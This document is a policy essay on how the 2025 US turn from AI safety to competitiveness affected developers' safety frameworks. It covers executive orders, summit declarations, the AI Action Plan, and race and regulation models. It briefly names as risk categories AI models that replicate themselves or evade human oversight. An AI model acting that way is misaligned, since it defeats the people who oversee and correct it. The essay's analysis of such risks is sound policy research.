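# The 2025 political turn from AI safety to competitiveness and its effect on AI companies' safety policies

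## Safety frameworks and government policy before January 2025

During 2025 the United States government, and to some extent other governments, shifted the main focus of their policy on advanced AI from safety to competitiveness. The shift began in January, and over the next two years several leading developers loosened the safety commitments they had published for their most capable models. Other commitments stayed in place or grew stricter, and some new ones appeared.

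Most of those commitments are in safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they will test for, and respond to, catastrophic risks from their most capable models. Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models, used "catastrophic" to mean roughly thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by an AI model. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. These were the three detailed policies available for comparison in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. All three cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that could copy themselves or automate AI research.

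### How one rule works

The core of a framework is a set of if-then rules. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain protections in place before going further. The rule on weapons of mass destruction in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the version in force when the political turn began, is a good example because Anthropic spelled out every step.

Anthropic's framework starts with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use them. To judge whether the help is significant, Anthropic compares what an attacker with funding, up to a year and no specialist knowledge could do with full access to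 the model and what the same attacker could do with the online resources of 2023. Because the year is fixed, a competitor's dangerous release doesn't make Anthropic's own model look safer, as it would if the baseline were whatever rival chatbots offer today.

The company's staff run a quick check on new models and a full assessment on any that is notably more capable than the last one they fully assessed. "Notably more capable" means a fourfold rise in "effective compute" (a measure combining raw computing power with better algorithms) or six months' worth of improvements made after initial training. In the full assessment, they test versions without safety training, because someone who stole the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) could remove that training. If the company can't make the case that the model is well short of the threshold, it must act as though the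 model has crossed it.

Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must meet two ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) standards. The deployment standard covers misuse. Anthropic must show through red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break the protections, that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent, seriously dangerous help. The security standard covers theft of the model's weights by criminals, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and most insiders, but not by state programmes that target Anthropic specifically. Anthropic expected the security standard alone to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees.

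The last component is the pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not in place. Anthropic's framework, the most demanding of its day, included several steps before a full pause. If the company could not meet the ASL-3 standards immediately, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking certain responses or moving the weights to an isolated network. Failing that, the company would withdraw the model from use, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any model of equal or greater capability until it met the security standard. It could then resume training even if it had not met the misuse standard. Anthropic said that, given the interim options, the stronger restrictions should rarely be necessary.

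OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) reached a similar result by having staff rate each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or below, and would develop it further only if that risk was high or below. Google DeepMind's first framework was looser. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) described tests to warn when a model was nearing a "Critical Capability Level", followed by a mitigation plan that would weigh the overall benefits and risks. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, objected that the document linked no safeguard to any test result, and that it often used the word "aim" but never "commit". On that reading, Google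 had published a research plan with few commitments that a later revision could break.

### What governments asked for

In July 2023 the Biden White House secured voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies made eight promises:

- to red-team their models
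- to share information about risks with governments and each other
- to protect unreleased weights
- to reward outsiders who report flaws
- to help people recognise AI-generated content
- to publish what their models can and cannot do
- to study risks to society
- to apply AI to large social problems

None of these is a capability threshold or a promise to pause. The companies intended to follow them until regulation covered the same issues.

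The White House created no mechanism to check whether companies kept their voluntary commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average was 54%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, meaning that the researchers found no published evidence, though a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. Still, the scores show that public follow-through was patchy before the political turn, when the White House supported the commitments.

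President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It was much the most forceful step that Washington took in this period, and its exact content matters for everything that came later. The relevant section, published in the Federal Register (2023), rested on the Defense Production Act, a statute that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "potential dual-use foundation model". Until Commerce set its own definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Such a company had to tell the government about:

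- its current and planned training runs, and how it protected them against sophisticated threats
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how it protected those
- the model's results in red-team tests, along with the measures the company had taken to meet safety objectives

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until then, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence events, and self-replication. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster had a separate reporting duty, with an interim threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second.

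These were only duties to report. The section set no passing mark for the tests and gave Commerce no power to hold back a model that did badly. The order did not require developers to have a safety framework or follow one. The legal basis for even the reporting duty was uncertain. Analysts at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, argued that Biden had no statutory authority for some of the provisions, because earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible supply and production crises and Biden was using it to regulate.

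President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The rescission could end a duty to report, but the order had never required companies to keep a safety framework. Wang and colleagues point out that the rescission left in place the separate voluntary commitments of 2023.

The US and UK governments also founded safety institutes in 2023 to test advanced AI models. The American institute was part of NIST, the agency Biden had assigned to work on red-team guidance, and it later made testing agreements with developers. The British institute grew out of the government's preparations for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November, where four major developers agreed to let an outside body test their systems before public release (pre-deployment testing). The British institute relied on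 the companies' voluntary cooperation, and by late April 2024 three of the four had yet to give it access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

Governments did ask for safety frameworks at the next summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 Britain and South Korea announced that 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including all the leading American developers, Mistral from France and Zhipu from China. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, committed each signatory to publish a framework for severe risks by the next summit, which France was to host in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable unless mitigated, and explain how the company would stay within them. All 16 companies also made a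 pause commitment, promising in the extreme "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold.

The companies signed the 2024 AI safety commitments voluntarily. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and added that regulation would obviously have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, called the commitments a foundation for domestic regulation. Both expected legislation to follow, but Congress had not passed any by January 2025.

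The dates of the first three frameworks show that the companies were not simply complying with official requests, though two of them cited government policy. Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden's order. It credited a design by the evaluation group ARC Evals (later METR) along with "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the EU and the United States. OpenAI followed that December and presented its framework as one way of meeting the July 2023 commitments. Google DeepMind published on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. The company appears to have timed the release for the summit, but the date doesn't prove that the summit was the reason for publishing.

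The Seoul deadline probably had more influence on the companies that published frameworks later. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, up from the three METR counted in August 2024. Some of the nine additional companies might have written one anyway, but a public promise to two governments, with a deadline, is the obvious explanation for so many in so short a time.

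### Open to revision from the start

Each of these documents included a procedure for changing it, or at least a warning that it might change. OpenAI called its framework a living document and left decisions on changes to its leadership, though the board could reverse them. An internal Safety Advisory Group would give advice, but OpenAI said it could not "filibuster". Google DeepMind described its framework as exploratory and expected it to "evolve significantly". At Anthropic, the board approved any changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, and the company had to publish a new version before it took effect. The Seoul text also allowed companies' approaches to evolve, provided that they publicly explained their reasons.

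Anthropic used its procedure to revise its safety policy in October 2024, three weeks before the presidential election. It made the policy stricter or more open in some ways, adding a threshold for models that can automate AI research and a roughly annual outside review of whether the company had followed its own procedures. Other changes loosened the policy. A model's ability to replicate autonomously no longer triggered the ASL-3 safeguards, only further testing and preparation. The interval for reassessing a model as techniques improved went from three months to six. Anthropic said the three-month schedule had pushed staff into running frequent tests when they could have been improving the methods.

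The most telling change was in how Anthropic's policy treated rivals. In 2023 Anthropic had said it would not relax its safeguards because other companies' models were dangerous too, as it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose reckless AI development was about to cause a global catastrophe, and even then Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments. The 2024 policy contains a competitor clause, which lets a developer adjust its safeguards according to what rivals do. If another frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It argued that its marginal risk, the risk its models added to what a reckless competitor's models already created, would be small.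 If it used the clause, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation.

That footnote predates the political turn, and it already contains the reasoning a company would need to justify weaker safeguards in a race. Anyone who blames Washington for such reasoning has to explain why it appeared while Biden was president.

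Loose wording gave companies more discretion. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. The benchmark is strict for such a young field, and the set includes documents published after January 2025, but the loose wording is easy to verify. Most of the companies attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to their biggest decisions, including whether to pause. These phrases let a company do less than outsiders expected without changing its policy, so comparing successive versions would not reveal this.

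No US law required AI companies to have a safety framework in January 2025, so the political turn cannot have weakened the frameworks by repealing such a law. Companies were already free to loosen their frameworks, and Anthropic had begun to do so. The question is whether developers would have made the same revisions at the same time if the government's priorities had stayed the same as in 2024. Competition and experience of how burdensome the rules were to apply gave developers reasons to loosen them under any president. Evidence of a political effect must therefore be something in the revisions' timing, their content or the companies' stated reasons that these two factors do not explain.

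## What the political turn changed in law and in official language

During 2025 the Trump administration removed a few legal duties from AI developers, none of which concerned safety frameworks. The official attitude to AI safety, and what companies could expect from the federal government, changed much more than the law did. A company can drop a report as soon as the law stops requiring it, but may take months to revise its safety policy after it stops expecting regulation, and need not mention politics when it does.

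### The two orders of January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office. His *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, with the AI order 59th on the list. In it he complained about diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, but gave no reason specific to AI. According to the trade publication CIO Dive, he called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome and bad for innovation.

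The revocation ended developers' duty to report to the government. It also ended Biden's instruction to the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that might be useful for cyberattacks. Trump kept the legal powers behind both measures. The Defense Production Act, the basis for the developers' reporting duty, remained in force. The cloud instruction was based on a national emergency over foreign hacking, first declared in 2015, and Trump informed Congress in March 2025 that the emergency was still in effect.

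Much of the rest of the order assigned work to government agencies. The safety section gave the Energy Department 270 days to build tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats, and the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to assess how AI might help someone make such weapons. Both deadlines had passed by the end of July 2024. Revoking the order could not undo finished work, but it removed the instruction to continue, including with a yearly assessment of AI risks to critical infrastructure.

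Three days later Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). The order made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump told three of his advisers to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and identify any that might obstruct that policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed, and offer companies any available exemptions in the meantime. The advisers also had 180 days to produce an action plan.

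In the replacement order, the word "safe" appears only in the title of Biden's order, and the word "risk" does not appear. Like the revocation, the new order did not change companies' safety frameworks or voluntary commitments.

### DeepSeek and the race with China

In the same month, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a model that rivalled leading American systems and let anyone download it for free. American politicians who talked about an AI race could now point to a specific competitor.

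Trump had revoked Biden's order before the alarm over DeepSeek took hold, so the release did not start the political turn. It also did not remove any duty from American companies. Some of the political response called for more restrictions. The Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) mentions moves in Congress to limit the use of DeepSeek over security concerns. Officials who wanted fewer burdens on American developers could also want tight controls on Chinese ones for the same reason.

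DeepSeek mattered more for the argument about pausing. A company that stopped work until its safeguards were ready had always risked losing customers to less careful rivals, but now critics could also say that it was handing an advantage to China. This reasoning predated DeepSeek, since Anthropic had written its competitor clause three months earlier, but the case was easier to make once a strong Chinese model was available.

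### Safety in the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris declarations

Governments outside the United States were also giving safety less prominence, as official statements from three international summits show. The UK government published the first, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the leaders' and ministers' texts from the second summit, and the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Paris statement with its list of signatories.

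| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who endorsed it | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, the UK and China | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU. The US and UK joined both texts and China neither | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. China signed; the US and UK did not |
| Place of safety | The main subject | One of three linked goals, with innovation and inclusivity | One of several qualities that AI should have, plus a short passage about the earlier summits |
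| Dangers named | Misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | Help with chemical or biological weapons; models that evade human oversight or replicate themselves | Harm to the integrity of information, along with concerns about inequality, energy and market concentration |
| Next step on severe risks | Safety testing by developers, and shared research | Proposals for risk thresholds before the Paris summit | None |

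At Bletchley the governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and said their developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. They also endorsed a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, so economic benefits were on the agenda from the start. In Seoul the leaders put innovation on the same level as safety, but the ministers became more specific about danger. They planned to work with companies and researchers to define the point at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the French summit.

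The Paris statement contains no such proposals and doesn't mention the plan. Its signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and said they "note" the voluntary commitments made there. That was a weak response, because 16 companies had promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit. The signatories didn't distinguish companies that had worked hard on their frameworks from those that had published nothing, and they set up no procedure for checking whether the frameworks had been published or were any good.

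The change in emphasis began well before the 2024 US election, so Trump was not its only cause. In May 2024 the leaders in Seoul were already calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit". The French organisers wanted the event to bring investment to Europe's AI industry, the Associated Press reported, and President Macron advertised his country's nuclear electricity with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". The hosts may also have softened the wording in the hope of an American signature, but Trump's government refused to sign.

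### Vance's speech and the two refusals

Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he set out four aims: to keep American AI the world's standard, to avoid excessive regulation, to keep AI free of ideological bias and to make it good for workers. People remembered his line that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He said it would be won by building, and gave power plants and chip factories as examples.

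He said more about danger than that line suggests. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and to stop adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities that threaten everyone. Without naming China or DeepSeek, he warned about cheap technology that authoritarian regimes subsidise and export, and said that anyone who isn't paying for a product is the product. Near the end, he said that concerns about safety would not all "go out the window", but that "focus matters".

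Vance's argument about regulation was more important for AI companies. He noted that the firms calling most aggressively for rules were often those that already led the market. When such a firm asks for safety regulation, he said, governments should ask whether the public or the firm will benefit. This is a reasonable worry, because a small startup would struggle to meet a law as demanding as Anthropic's security standard. But the argument doesn't apply to voluntary frameworks, which burden the company that adopts them but not its smaller competitors. Vance gave companies reason to expect skepticism if they asked for regulation, but no reason to drop their own safeguards. He didn't mention the Seoul commitments.

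Nextgov's *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit* (2025) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, who welcomed Vance's speech as a break with the "pessimistic and foreboding" tone of earlier summits. Other analysts defended safety protocols and consumer protection rules. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* credited Vance with resetting the international debate. This overstates the effect of a 15-minute speech, because the Paris statement had already moved far from safety.

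The United States and Britain declined to sign the statement, although the French and Indian hosts had persuaded China to sign (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). The US government gave no reason. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but found it too vague about global governance and too weak on national security. The Law Gazette concluded that the two countries had apparently refused for opposite reasons.

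Some doubted the British explanation. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said it was hard to see exactly what the government objected to. Downing Street denied that it was following the Trump administration. But UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners.

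In July the British minister Baroness Twycross (2025) repeated the February explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. The government's explanation was therefore consistent, though it may not have been complete. Twycross also wrote that the government still intended to introduce AI legislation, and promised to keep the burden on businesses low. The refusal is therefore poor evidence that Britain had given up on regulating AI, and shows at most that the government preferred to talk about security.

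### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, the White House published the plan that Trump had ordered in January. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) starts from the premise that the United States is in a race for global dominance. It presents its proposals as policy recommendations for the federal government, so publication alone did not create or remove any duties for developers.

Some of the recommendations went directly against the broader safety agenda of the Biden years. *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a proposal to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. This framework is the government's voluntary guide to managing AI risks, and is separate from the companies' safety frameworks. CSET points out that the guide doesn't specifically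 mention misinformation, so that part of the proposal was purely symbolic.

The plan also called for new purchasing guidelines so that government contractors would use only language models that were objective and free from "top-down ideological bias". Trump signed an executive order on the subject the same day. This gave companies that wanted federal business a commercial reason to care about the administration's views on AI. The condition did not cover whether developers tested their models for catastrophic risks.

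On national security, the plan was much closer to Biden's approach. The last two headings in its table of contents are about putting the government at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models, and about investing in biosecurity. In a passage that the think tank CNAS (2025) reproduced, the plan promises to stop malicious actors from misusing or stealing advanced technology and to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". The plan also calls for NIST to examine Chinese frontier models for alignment with the Communist Party's directives. This is a different kind of test, but it still requires a government body that knows how to evaluate models.

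Groups that wanted stronger oversight liked many parts of the plan. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, praised its attention to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. LawAI also approved of its support for interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its answers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, counted six areas in which the plan would increase oversight or reduce risk. These endorsements carry some weight because neither group was an obvious ally of a deregulatory White House.

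Officials still wanted to know whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, but they would now depend on the developer's cooperation to find out. Biden had made reporting compulsory. Under the plan, the renamed US safety institute was to work with leading developers on security threats, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*.

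### The attempts to block state laws

With no federal safety law and a president opposed to heavy regulation, the states became the most likely source of binding rules for American developers. Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws failed to get one through Congress in 2025, so state legislatures could still require safety frameworks and other measures that the federal government would not.

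Trump returned to the issue that December in Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), saying he had already revoked his "predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry". This was a strong description, since the revoked order's main requirement for developers was to send reports. Vance had also used the verb "paralyze" in Paris to describe the effect of restricting AI development.

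An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state statute. A president who dislikes a state law can have government lawyers challenge it in court, or put conditions on federal money where Congress has allowed that. Companies must keep obeying the law until a court blocks it or Congress overrides it. The December order therefore did not release developers from any state requirement when Trump signed it. But it showed that the administration would support developers who objected to one, which may have made them more inclined to delay spending on compliance.

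### How far companies' expectations changed

The legal changes were much less dramatic than the speeches, which can make the political turn look larger than it was. Biden was already concerned with competitiveness by the end of his term. On 14 January 2025, six days before he left office, he signed an order on the infrastructure needed for American economic competitiveness in AI. Trump's list of revocations included orders as recent as 16 January but not this one, which he did not revoke until 23 July, according to notes in the U.S. Code. The new administration was apparently content to leave Biden's policy on AI infrastructure in place for six months.

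Both parties in Congress also remained interested in AI policy. The House Science Committee (2026) cited a December 2024 report by a bipartisan House task force in the background paper for its January 2026 hearing on the Action Plan. This is only modest evidence of continuity, because a hearing does not oblige companies to do anything.

The political turn still changed what companies could expect from the government. A developer that expected regulation to follow the Seoul commitments, as Bengio and Hendrycks did, had a practical reason to write a demanding framework. It would be ready when similar rules became law, and its framework might influence them. By the end of February 2025, that reason was much weaker in the United States. The president had made AI dominance the official goal, and the vice president had told an international audience that companies asking for safety rules might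 be acting out of self-interest. A company that loosened its framework could also expect less criticism from the White House than before.

Expectations later changed again. The Congressional Research Service notes that some tasks in an executive order Trump signed in June 2026 resemble those in the Biden order he had revoked. But a company revising its framework in the spring of 2025 had to work with the signals available then.

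Those signals favoured weakening some safeguards but not others. A developer that wanted to please the administration had little reason to cut its tests for biological weapons risks or its defences against the theft of model weights, because the administration cared about both. It had more reason to drop its work on persuasion, one of the four risk areas in OpenAI's framework, because persuasion was close to misinformation, a topic that officials wanted to remove from government guidance. A pause commitment was also hard to reconcile with the new policy, because it could require a leading American company to stop while its Chinese competitors continued.

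## How a change of politics could alter a company's safety policy

A company doesn't need an order from the government to rewrite its safety framework. A change in official priorities can alter what the company gains by keeping a promise or loses by dropping it. There are four ways this could happen:

- Binding rules for every rival become less likely, so there is less to gain from complying early.
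- Officials describe AI as a race with China, which makes a competitor clause easier to justify.
- The government gives contracts to companies it likes and punishes companies it doesn't.
- Officials and others stop objecting when a company retreats, so retreat does less damage to its reputation.

### A worked example

Suppose a company keeps its pause commitment only if

r × G + S > t × L

Here r is the chance that binding rules will soon cover all the company's rivals, and G is what the company would gain from already complying when the rules arrive. S is the value of the promise to the company's reputation. On the other side, t is the chance that the company will have to pause, and L is what it would lose from the delay. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates, and G is 20 in every case.

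| Situation | r | S | t | L | Benefit | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules fairly likely | 0.5 | 12 | 0.2 | 100 | 22 | 20 | Keep |
| Rules unlikely | 0.1 | 12 | 0.2 | 100 | 14 | 20 | Drop |
| Stronger market rivalry | 0.5 | 12 | 0.2 | 130 | 22 | 26 | Drop |
| Less damage to reputation | 0.5 | 9 | 0.2 | 100 | 19 | 20 | Drop |
| Models closer to the threshold | 0.5 | 12 | 0.25 | 100 | 22 | 25 | Drop |

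In each of the last four rows, outsiders would see the company delete the same promise. Politics explains the second row and possibly the fourth, but market rivalry alone explains the third, and technical progress alone explains the last.

Politics also matters only to a company that is already close to dropping its promise. With the original numbers, the company drops the promise once r falls to 0.4. If it valued its reputation at 25, it would keep the promise even with no prospect of regulation. The same change in Washington could therefore alter one developer's safety policy but not another's.

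The formula leaves out a company's own wish to avoid a disaster. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) also mostly treated companies as if they cared only about profit, an assumption they called a kind of worst case and did not find plausible. A company that cares about safety for its own sake would keep its promise in more situations, but a lower r or a higher L would still push it towards dropping the promise.

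### The expected arrival of regulation

A voluntary pause raises costs only for the company that makes it, while a law raises them for its rivals too. Askell and colleagues argued that this is probably why drug companies don't compete by skimping on safety, even though they also benefit from speed. Regulation, liability and market pressure have raised the minimum safety standard for all of them. An AI developer that expects such a minimum soon can treat its safety framework as an early investment in meeting it.

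Economists have mostly studied the threat of regulation in the context of pollution. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) modelled agreements that polluters join because legislation might otherwise follow. Some evidence suggests that such threats work. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) found that American firms released fewer toxic chemicals where the threat of regulation had grown. However, the paper measured that threat by membership of conservation groups, which can also put a firm's reputation at risk, so the result may combine two of the four channels.

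In much of this work, firms act to prevent a law, whereas the company in the worked example is preparing for one. The difference matters because a firm trying to prevent a law may do more when the law becomes less likely. *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) shows why with a simple game. An industry first chooses how much pollution to cut voluntarily. A green group then decides whether to pay for a political campaign, and if it does, a law requiring a cut of 0.5 passes with some probability. The industry can make the campaign not worth paying for by voluntarily cutting 0.5 − (campaign cost ÷ probability that the law passes). Cutting pollution costs the industry the square of the amount cut.

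If the campaign costs 0.05, their formulas give these results:

- At a 90% chance of passage, the industry cuts 0.44 voluntarily. This is expensive, but the law is nearly certain otherwise.
- At 50%, it would have to cut 0.4 to keep the group out, and prefers to do nothing and take its chances.
- At 15%, a cut of only 0.17 is enough, so it acts again.
- Below 10%, the group never campaigns and the industry does nothing.

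When regulation becomes less likely, companies can therefore reduce their voluntary action, increase it or end it. Lyon and Maxwell offered the model to explain why American companies were cutting greenhouse gas emissions while the Bush administration rejected the Kyoto climate treaty and any mandatory limits.

There is more evidence that AI companies adopted safety policies to prepare for regulation than to avert it, since they told the White House in 2023 that their commitments would last until regulation covered the same issues. But nobody outside the companies knows how much they also hoped to make regulation seem unnecessary. If that hope was strong, the effect of the political turn on their safety frameworks is hard to predict even in theory.

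A threat to a whole industry also encourages free-riding. In an example from *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003), two identical firms can avoid a pollution tax by jointly cutting emissions from 20 units to 16. If both take part, each earns 96. If only one does, it makes the whole cut and earns 84, while the other earns 100. If neither does, both pay the tax and earn 64. The stable outcome is that exactly one firm takes part, because it earns more than it would under the tax, and the other earns more than it would by joining.

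This may help to explain why some AI developers wrote much stricter frameworks than others, even though they all faced the same threat of regulation. The comparison with factories is limited, because a clean factory can make up for a dirty one's pollution, but a careful AI developer can't reduce the danger from a rival's model. It can only make the industry look responsible enough to avoid regulation.

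The worked example also treats the chance of regulation as outside a company's control. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003), that chance results from a lobbying contest between polluters and environmentalists. Similarly, Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks, blames AI companies for the race because they spent years stalling regulation, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow*. If he is right, the companies caused some of the political turn themselves, and it makes little sense to treat politics as an outside force.

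The threat of regulation may affect what companies do more than what they write. Short and Toffel's *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep promises to regulate themselves when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made those promises without an explicit threat of sanctions. If the same holds for AI companies, the end of Biden's reporting duty could have weakened their safety practices without any change to their published frameworks. But those frameworks were voluntary, and Short and Toffel found voluntary promises more reliable.

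### Race language

A company that uses a competitor clause has to argue that reckless rivals will go ahead whatever the company does. That argument sounds self-serving from a company with a product to sell, but less so when senior officials have already made it. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes Vance's warning that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." It also quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth was talking about military systems, but a developer could use the same argument for its own release decisions.

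Formal models of AI races suggest that talk of a race could change companies' decisions as well as their excuses. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without a disaster. The quantity most relevant to race language is enmity, the paper's term for how much a team minds a rival winning. At an enmity of zero, a team doesn't mind at all, and at one it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

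In the version of the model where no team knows anyone's skill and the range of skill equals the range of safety choices, two teams with an enmity of one face a 50% probability of disaster. If enmity falls to a half, the probability falls to zero. With five teams, the same change reduces it from 80% to 60%. Vance's warning about enslavement implies an enmity close to one towards China. A developer that came to share that view would rationally accept more risk to win, even if its technology and competitors had not changed.

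These numbers depend on the assumption that the race has one winner and a large prize, which may not be true of the real contest. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that being first may bring no advantage in AI, since followers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that rivalry can make companies release AI too early, but can also make them wait and let others experiment.

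A company's safety policy may depend more on what it expects its rival to do than on how much it could gain by winning. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. When the danger is low, the firms race. When it is high enough, they can sustain mutual restraint, and racing regardless is no longer stable. At levels in between, both racing and restraint are stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects from the other.

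In one of their examples from this middle range, a firm with a small lead can slow to the pace of safety research while its rival catches up. If the rival then slows down too, both firms stay safe and the leader was right to wait. If the rival will race whatever happens, the leader races too, because waiting earns it about 1.5% less. Officials who insist that China will never slow down could therefore lead a company to race when it would otherwise have held back, without changing its profits or the danger. This is an inference from the model, which does not include a government, though Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

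The two models differ on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger was lowest when teams knew nothing about anyone's abilities, because a team that knows its rival is close has a reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, since a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms can respond to each other over time, which is closer to how the AI industry works, since companies repeatedly release new AI systems and revise their policies.

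Few experiments have tested any of this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices brought a higher immediate payoff but raised the player's risk of a setback on winning or tying the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The data did not support the researchers' predictions that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect their choices.

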